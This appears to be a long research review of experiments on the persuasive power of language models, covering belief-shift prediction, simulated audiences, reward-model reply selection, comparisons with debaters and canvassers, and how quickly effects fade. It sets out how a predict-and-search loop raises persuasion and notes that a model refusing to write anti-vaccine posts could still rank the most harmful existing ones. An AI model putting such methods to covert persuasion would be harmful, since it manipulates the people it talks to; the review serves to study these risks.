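Shen and colleagues had language models predict people's final beliefs from the transcript of a conversation and the person's starting belief. The best of the four models, GPT-4o, reached a correlation of 0.46 with the actual shifts.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o did only slightly better than a forecaster who guessed the average shift for everyone. The average participant moved by 3.3 points on the 0 to 100 scale, but individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so that forecaster's typical error would be about 22 points. GPT-4o's, measured the same way, was 20. GPT-4o predicted an average shift of 2.0 points, which was too low, while Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1 points, nearly twice the real figure. All four models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

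The forecasters also had an easier task than a manipulator would, because they could read everything the person had said during the conversation, including any sign that the person was changing their mind. A manipulator has to choose words before seeing the reply. Background information about the person, such as age and personality scores, added little. With it, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.384 to 0.424.

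The study also casts doubt on searching for the most manipulative wording and assuming it will work best. Even the best automated score, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation seemed, had a correlation of only 0.14 with how far people moved, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation. A chatbot that uses plenty of manipulative language can change fewer minds than one that avoids it.

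Asking for people's beliefs only at the end of a conversation also hides how those beliefs changed during it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's views and asked for a new rating after every message. About half of the people barely changed their views. The rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. A program trained on the ratings taken after the second message might have optimized for a change that was already fading by the fourth.

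Moore and colleagues then tried to build a simulated person who would respond in the same way. The common approach is to tell a language model to play the part, but these simulated people did not change their beliefs as real ones did. Another language model, acting as judge, gave them about 65 out of 100 for being humanlike, compared with 80 for real participants. The researchers' simulator, which has an explicit network of related beliefs, scored 81. It breaks each message into separate arguments, uses them to raise or lower the relevant beliefs, and only then writes a reply. The scores are weak evidence of realism because the judge was itself a language model.

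The ranking of the AI persuaders also depended on the choice of simulator. The plain simulated person moved towards even a naive persuader, while the one with the belief network moved slightly away. Dezfouli and colleagues found the same problem when they swapped their adversaries. A program that practises on an agreeable language model may become very good at persuading similar models but not people.

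Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* by varying the simulated targets. Using trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, they had language models play prosecutors trying to persuade simulated courts. Some courts weighed the evidence rationally, while others stuck to their first impression or overreacted to each new fact. Small models trained on a mixture of these courts shifted beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only on rational ones. But the targets in the final tests were also language models, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would carry over to a jury.

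### Simulated audiences

A propagandist doesn't need to predict each person's response if a model can predict how a population will respond on average. Chaudhary and Penn's idea of testing messages on silicon subjects depends on such predictions. Researchers have tested models' ability to make them in two stages, starting with whether models can predict the opinions people already hold.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured this in a convenient unit. A simulator is worth as many respondents as a random poll would need to match its average accuracy:

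worth = *V* / *G*

Here *V* is the variance of a single person's answer and *G* is the simulator's average squared error. Suppose 60 percent of people support a policy and 40 percent oppose it. Then *V* is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If a model predicts 70 and 30 percent, *G* is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A simulator that typically missed by this much would be as accurate as a survey of 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 randomly chosen people.

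That is about as good as the best models were on 961 older survey questions. On those, the sixteen models that Bang and colleagues tested were worth between 6 and 23 respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 23 and GPT-6 Astra at 21. The range was higher, from 7 to 49, on 250 questions from polls that came out after the models' training, mainly because most of those polls were from the United States and Western Europe, where the models predict best. For surveys in Africa, Latin America and other places with less text online, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

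Using several models hardly helps, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

Real data helps much more. On a set of weekly American polls, the best model was worth 31 respondents alone and about 50 with the real answers to half of the survey. For subgroups such as young people or Republicans, it was worth 27 respondents alone and 163 when the researchers gave it the overall result. So a campaign with one decent national poll could use a model to estimate the views of many smaller groups fairly well.

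Predicting what would change people's minds is a separate and harder stage than finding out what they think. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do it. They collected 70 US survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants and had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each message. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human predictors. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain it. In a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

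Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 was much better at ranking messages than at estimating their effects, which it put at about twice their actual size. A ranking may be enough for a propagandist. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccines. Bickley notes that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most harmful ones from a set of existing posts.

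Smaller models have done worse. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three cheap models, all at least a generation old, to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. The simulated answers looked realistic and missed the real ones by about 25 points on average, hardly more than ordinary regression models did. But the language models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as those of the regression models. A model that gives everyone a plausible answer may still miss the small difference between people who read a message and people who didn't.

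The simulations were worst on behaviour. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11). Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people, the correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 depending on the prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the models generally lowered their predictions for belief, but their predictions for action changed haphazardly. The models seem to predict that people who have been convinced will act on it, which real people often fail to do. This matters to anyone seeking votes or money, because they need people to act and not only to agree.

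*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models correctly predicted the direction of several effects on people's beliefs, but often not the size. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found that predictions of behaviour from text could fail badly under new experimental conditions, and were sometimes the opposite of what people did.

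Further training on human data improves models' predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, their best model's predictions were 26 percent closer to the spread of human answers than before this training. Detailed information about individuals also helps with some questions. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But survey answers are fairly stable, and repeating someone's opinions is easier than predicting what would change those opinions.

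### How much a search could gain

A ranking of messages is useful only if the messages differ in how well they work. Suppose their true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and a model's predictions correlate with those effects at *r*. Someone who picks the message with the highest prediction out of *k* can expect to beat an average message by

gain = *r* × *σ* × *E*(*k*)

where *E*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for 10 messages, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. If *r* is 0.5 and the messages' effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best-looking message out of 1,000 will be about 0.5 × 1 × 3.2 = 1.6 points better than average. Searching a million messages raises that to only about 2.4 points.

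Tuckute and colleagues got large effects from predictions with a correlation of only 0.38 because sentences differ greatly in how strongly they activate the brain's language areas. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that political advertisements differ much less in how much they persuade people, so searching for the most persuasive one would gain less. Conversations may vary more than advertisements, which would make a search more useful. But the formula assumes that predictions stay equally accurate for the most unusual messages, which is unlikely because of extrapolation error.

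Outside the laboratory, advertising platforms already predict which advertisement a user is most likely to click on and use the prediction to decide what to show. They can do this because clicks are quick to record and don't require users to change their minds.

Researchers have made less progress in steering beliefs. Shen and colleagues predicted how much people's beliefs would change but did not use the predictions to choose what the assistant said. Cheng and colleagues trained their persuaders on simulated courts and then tested them on other language models. Ashokkumar and colleagues came closest to a working tool, since anyone with several draft messages could have a model rank them and then send the best. That would give a campaign a modest advantage with the average reader, but it would help much less against a particular person, whose reaction the models still predict poorly even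 when given the whole conversation.

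## How persuasive are language models in conversation?

Language models can already change people's minds without a separate response model choosing their words. In the largest recent experiments, about fifteen minutes of chat moved opinions on ordinary policy questions by more than 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with about one point for a typical political advertisement. Skilled human persuaders using the same chat window moved opinions less. Most of the change faded within months.

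### From parity to a lead

Older models were not clearly more persuasive than people. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies in 2025 and found no significant difference. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message.

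In early comparisons, the human persuaders often had little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others exchanged messages with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

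People who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4 percent with Claude and 78.0 percent with a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1 percent with Claude and 62.4 percent with a human. Claude's false arguments therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 points, nearly twice the drop caused by human persuaders, who had money at stake. Even so, people rejected Claude's wrong answers slightly more often than they accepted them.

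The advantage over human persuaders depended on the model. In a second experiment, where the persuader was DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, people chose the persuader's answer 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for the human persuaders in the first experiment. This difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

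Claude's lead also shrank by roughly one point with each question, from about 13 points at the start. The decline came mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, and people followed its advice less after they had confidently rejected one of its false claims. Human persuaders showed no such decline. But Claude had to mislead people about half the time, which made it easy to catch. A propagandist whose chatbot told the truth nine times out of ten might keep people's trust for much longer.

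The human persuaders in the quiz wrote only about 14 words per question, compared with about 70 for Claude, so money alone may not have been enough to make them serious opponents.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found stronger effects in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Several of the researchers are from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 295 human persuaders and several leading models tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. They published the results in June 2026 and added a follow-up in November.

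The first three experiments measured changes in agreement with one of ten British policy positions. A computer randomly assigned each participant to a typed chat with a human persuader, a typed chat with a persuading model, or a neutral typed chat as a control. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Participants could leave after the second exchange, but conversations with a persuader typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes.

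The weakest human group was ordinary people from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. The second group had come through a four-round persuasion tournament that the researchers ran beforehand. The third group were debaters who had competed at world championship level, and each held about five practice conversations before the experiment. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and gave them the issues a week in advance. Experts could also win cash bonuses of £1,000.

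The models were more persuasive than every group:

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Models' lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The models' 4.6-point lead over the debaters comes from pooling the experiments. The lead is 6.0 points when the debaters are compared only with the models in their own experiment. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, but limiting the models to human speed and message length did, probably because the models could then make fewer factual claims.

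Human canvassers, typing at a keyboard, moved people by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and the models in the same experiment moved them by about 12.8. The canvassers' effect was more than half that of the models and several times what a political advertisement usually achieves. Much of the effect seems to come from having someone's attention for a quarter of an hour and answering their objections, whether a person or a model does it.

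The models won over 48 percent of the participants who had started out against the position, compared with between 24 and 34 percent for the human groups. The average shift therefore came partly from opponents, and not only from people who already half agreed.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for exceptional human persuaders but found none who did better than the models. After allowing for chance, they estimated that persuaders within a group differed from one another with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. To match the models, a debater would have to be more than six standard deviations (4.6 / 0.7) better than the average debater. The 0.7 is rough because each debater held only about 18 conversations. The analysis found no differences among the debaters, so the researchers substituted the average standard deviation from the other groups. Typing to a stranger may also hide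 most of what makes some people unusually persuasive, such as their voice and presence.

### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured persuasion with real money instead of a slider. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. The researchers chose this charity because the human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for it for seven years. The AI persuader, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

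The experiment had 2,888 participants. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The increase with Claude was more than three times as large, a difference of 14.7 pence per person. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more each.

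Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalize to real donations. AppcoUK's record supports this. Its 22,583 donors gave £824,297 of their own money, or about £36.50 each, while the participants gave away part of a pound that a researcher had just handed them.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested a wider range of behaviour, with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from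 the organisation behind the petition. The control group had a neutral chat instead, then the same chance to sign.

The conversations raised the share of people signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Effects on other actions were smaller or less certain. In the first experiment, people gave the organisation 8 pence more from bonuses of 50 pence to £4. They also clicked a button slightly more often to earn money for the organisation, but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded the child poverty petition.

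Success at changing opinions was only weakly correlated with success at getting signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

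These correlations are imprecise. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to stand out from chance, so the experiments can't rule out a moderate link. But the distinction is more convincing because opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. A campaigner who wants signatures may therefore do best with people who already agree but haven't yet signed.

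### Conversations about elections

Opinions about presidential candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 people took part in the United States. Another 1,530 took part in Canada and 2,118 in Poland.

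The American participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong support for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong support for Donald Trump). They then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The model received these answers and argued for one of the candidates over three rounds of messages, searching the internet when needed. After about six minutes with a pro-Harris model, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards her. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Models that argued for the candidate someone already preferred strengthened that preference only slightly.

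Nature published the experiments along with the referees' reports on an earlier draft, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), which covered only the American election and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. One referee doubted that a shift of two or three points would matter in a real election, where many other messages compete for attention. Another pointed out that a committed supporter could easily go from 100 to 98, and asked how many people had changed sides.

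Participants' answers about how they would vote partly address this. In the United States, people who had talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. For Trump, the difference was 2.2 points. With the models' standard instructions, the differences were larger in Canada, at 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. In Poland they were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki, with wide margins of error.

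Each of these figures compares two groups whose chatbots argued for opposite sides, so it overstates the effect of one chatbot. Among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris model, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points. All of these figures measure stated intentions, and nobody checked how the participants voted.

In the American experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained in a debriefing afterwards that it had instructions to persuade them. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how people respond to a chatbot that openly works for a candidate. Nature Asia (2025), by contrast, reported that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

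### How much of the change lasts

About a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained more than a month later, according to the referees' reports. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their comparison of models and human experts, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again. Five to ten months had passed since their conversations, and for most people it was close to ten.

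Among those who returned, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The models were still 1.5 points more persuasive. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, and neither Claude nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they donated.

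If a third of an effect remains after one month and a seventh after ten, most of the loss happens in the first month. This is a rough guess, because the two figures come from different experiments on different subjects. If it holds, a conversation in the last week of a campaign would matter far more than one in the spring.

The follow-up also helps to answer the doubt, which applies to all these experiments, that participants might have clicked carelessly or told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that neither possibility easily explains effects that last for months. Careless answers are the lesser worry, because random clicking would shrink the difference between the group that talked to a persuader and the control group. The researchers had also excluded people who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task.

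Participants' wish to please is harder to rule out as an explanation. The 1.9 points that remained suggest that some of the change was real, but they don't show how much of the original 12.9 points was. Some of the 11 points that disappeared may have been politeness that ended with the session. This matters less for the comparison with humans, because participants who wanted to please would presumably have done so for a human persuader too, so politeness could inflate both effects without creating the gap between them.

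### Paid strangers and typed messages

All of these experiments used paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour to people who had chosen to join an online study, many of them several times. The models' lead held in people's first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. But people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently.

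Typing also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared answers or start writing before the other person had replied. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but a real canvasser working by text message could use ready-made replies.

People might be more persuasive face to face, where an audience can see and hear them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention two findings that make this less certain. Political messages on video have been only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in writing, and adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Neither finding settles how persuasive people would be in person, such as in a courtroom or on a doorstep.

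The human persuaders were also strangers. The researchers warn that the models may not outperform friends or doctors, who can draw on years of trust. They did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might have done better than the debaters and canvassers.

Linch gives more weight to such gaps and places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This need not contradict the experiments, because Linch is judging a much broader skill that includes building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and inventing new ideologies. For a typed conversation between strangers, the experiments are better evidence than an overall impression of the world, but they provide very little evidence about whether a model could build a following over several years.

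The choice of topics also limits the results, because most of the positions concerned ordinary policy questions, on which many people have no settled view and nothing personal to lose by changing their minds. The smaller shift in the American presidential experiment suggests that firmer opinions move less, although the two studies used different models and scales. The actions also required little time or money. Signing a petition takes a minute, and participants could give Save the Children at most a pound. A person asked to hand over their savings has a much stronger reason to refuse.

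## What makes the models persuasive?

A chatbot might be more persuasive than a canvasser because it adapts to each person. From a few messages it could work out that someone is anxious about money or loyal to a party, and choose its words to suit. A manual of persuasion would need this kind of insight. A more mundane explanation is that a chatbot can produce relevant facts on almost any subject, and far more of them in fifteen minutes than a person can.

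Information about the target should help a model a great deal if insight matters most, but only a little if volume does. Limiting the length of the model's replies should do little harm if insight matters most, since one well-chosen sentence would still work, but should erase the model's lead if volume does. The evidence mostly favours volume, though some results make sense only if the choice of facts matters too.

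### Scale, training, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest test of what makes models persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had information about the participant. They also used GPT-4o to extract and rate 466,769 factual claims, after comparing a sample of its work with that of professional fact-checkers.

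| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Imitating earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to supply facts, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
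| Personalization | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, which companies train in different ways, size did not predict persuasiveness well. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both thought to be much larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although the two were probably the same size. That difference is slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

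The instructions drew on eight strategies from research on persuasion. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two strategies, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction. Both depend heavily on the individual listener, so they should have done well if insight into the listener were the main source of persuasion.

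Personalization means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient. The researchers tried three methods, using people's starting opinions, the reasons they wrote for those opinions and, in the later experiments, details such as age, education and party. No method added more than one point.

### How a reward model chooses a reply

A reward model is a program that scores a model's output. The one in the levers study was a response model, because its scores were predictions of how far a person's opinion would move. It worked as follows:

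1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, together with each person's change of opinion.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to predict the change from the conversation up to a given point.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies to the person's latest message.
4. The reward model scored every draft, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.
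5. When the person answered, the process started again.

Suppose someone objects that a new tram line would cost too much. One draft compares the cost with that of a new road, another describes a city where fares covered the running costs, and a third sympathizes about taxes. If the reward model predicts that these drafts would shift the person's opinion by 6, 5 and 3 points respectively, the program sends the first draft.

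This is the predict-and-search loop applied to political opinions, and it worked on new people. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations gave no clear benefit.

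More drafts would have brought only modest gains. In the formula for the gain a search can bring, *E*(*k*) is about 1.6 for 12 drafts, 1.9 for 20 and 3.2 for 1,000. Drafting 1,000 replies at every turn would therefore at best double the 2.3 points, and only if the reward model stayed accurate for unusual replies. Better predictions or more varied drafts would help more. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same strategy for all the drafts in a conversation, so letting the reward model also switch strategies might bring larger gains.

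Newer methods train models to persuade over a whole conversation. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, point out that the final result of a conversation doesn't show which messages worked. They therefore reward the model after each turn, based on the beliefs of simulated listeners, which can strengthen or weaken as the conversation goes on. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning in test environments built from records of people persuading each other, and even small models improved considerably. Success with simulated listeners may not carry over to people.

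### Claims per conversation

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. In the levers study, the instruction to supply facts raised claim density most. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the differences in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75 percent among commercial models.

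But the reward model doesn't fit this pattern well. It raised persuasion in open models by 2.3 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 points, or roughly a seventh of the gain. An extra claim may add more in a conversation that has few, but the reward model had probably also learned which facts to use or how to present them.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the model

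In their comparison of models with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to remove the models' lead in two ways. First, they invited 43 of the elite debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could chat with the model that had beaten them and see its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the model would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more per message and made 54 percent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the models' lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

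The researchers then limited the models' throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while an unrestricted model produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted models had to wait about 92 seconds and aim for an average of 51 words. They often missed the word target, so the researchers adjusted it every day to bring the overall average back towards 51. The final average was 55.

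The lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points. People stayed in the restricted conversations for about as many exchanges as in the unrestricted ones, so early exits can't explain the loss.

The restricted models made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each dropped by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by just over half as much, and they found the restricted models more human. The restriction seems to have reduced the information the models provided more than their rapport with people.

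### What the correlation leaves open

Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with models, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasion (*R*² = 0.89). The analysis used a logarithmic scale, so going from 6 claims to 12 counted as much as going from 12 to 24. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasion between humans and models.

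This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. A 294-word reply contains more claims than a 54-word one, but it also answers more objections, gives more detail, looks more thorough and leaves the reader less chance to think of a counterargument. Limiting the models changed all of these at once, so random assignment shows that length and speed together mattered, but not which change was responsible. In the researchers' analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which supports the explanation based on claims without ruling out the others.

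The thirteen averages are also weak evidence about individuals, because each covers between 179 and 1,717 conversations and so removes most of the differences between people. Claim density could therefore predict the averages almost perfectly and still predict poorly whether a particular reader will shift their view.

The comparison between the restricted models and the coached debaters fits the pattern badly. The models made about 12 claims per conversation but were no more persuasive than the debaters, who must have made only four or five, since coaching raised their count by about 1.6, or 54 percent. Either the debaters chose their claims better, or something else in their messages made up the difference.

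Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three ways in which more claims could persuade:

- Every claim might add a little.
- A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.
- People might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

If the second possibility is right, making many claims can partly substitute for insight into the listener, because a model that makes 37 claims doesn't need to know which one will work. A persuader who did know could make only that claim, so better knowledge of the listener could replace much of the volume. If people merely count arguments, such knowledge would be of little use.

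Liu and colleagues compared Claude with paid human persuaders in a quiz and proposed that models persuade by expressing more conviction. The later comparison with experts doesn't support this. The models in that study hedged less than the human persuaders but also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' advantage in persuasiveness.

### Chatbots that reduce conspiracy beliefs

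In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the effect remained two months later. Many researchers had thought that evidence hardly affects such beliefs. To find out why the conversations worked, the same researchers removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans (*Just the Facts*, 2026). Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and then talked to a model that argued against it.

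In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. No other change made a detectable difference, whether the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, told the model merely to inform, or warned people that it would try to change their minds. A warning may still have an effect too small for this experiment to detect, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of political persuasion, reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

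Shorter replies worked at least as well. An instruction to be brief halved the model's text and cut its claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation, yet belief still fell by 13.8 points. At the levers study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should have shrunk the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the effect was an estimated 2.7 points larger than in the standard conversation, with a plausible range from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The rate comes from British political issues and may not apply to conspiracy theories, but the result is hard to reconcile with every claim adding the same amount. The shortened replies kept most of the evidence and dropped much of the friendly talk.

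In the second experiment, GPT-5.2 either held a conversation or sent a single message. The single message had about 79 percent of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent. The model could tailor this message to the person, because it had their own account of the theory and could answer the reasons in it. Costello and colleagues suggest that giving the right counterevidence may matter more than giving a lot of it.

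The experiments could have missed modest differences. In the first, the researchers could expect to detect a change only if it removed more than half of the standard effect. What persuades people may also depend on the topic. Two good answers may be enough for someone who believes a theory for two stated reasons. A wide range of arguments may work better on someone with no firm view on rail ownership, because there is no particular reason for the model to rebut.

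People's opinion of the source also matters. The conversations reduced belief more among people who trusted AI, although belief still fell by more than 10 points among those with low trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect in conversations about economic misconceptions. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on an analysis of transcripts from the 2024 study. The participants most invested in their theories often resisted, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources. Wardle and colleagues argue that ratings before and after a chat don't show how these views of the chatbot affect people's responses.

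### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of the claims in the levers study were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The fact-checking system rated 81 percent of all claims as more true than false. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when it was instructed to supply facts and 78 percent under other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points. Training on persuasive conversations made the models more accurate but not clearly more persuasive.

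False claims could cause the extra persuasion, or they could be a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling a large Llama model to make up information. The model became no more persuasive, which suggests that false claims are a by-product. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a strong test. The comparison across all conditions is better evidence, because inaccurate claims did not clearly add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

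People barely noticed the inaccuracies. In the comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and both were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

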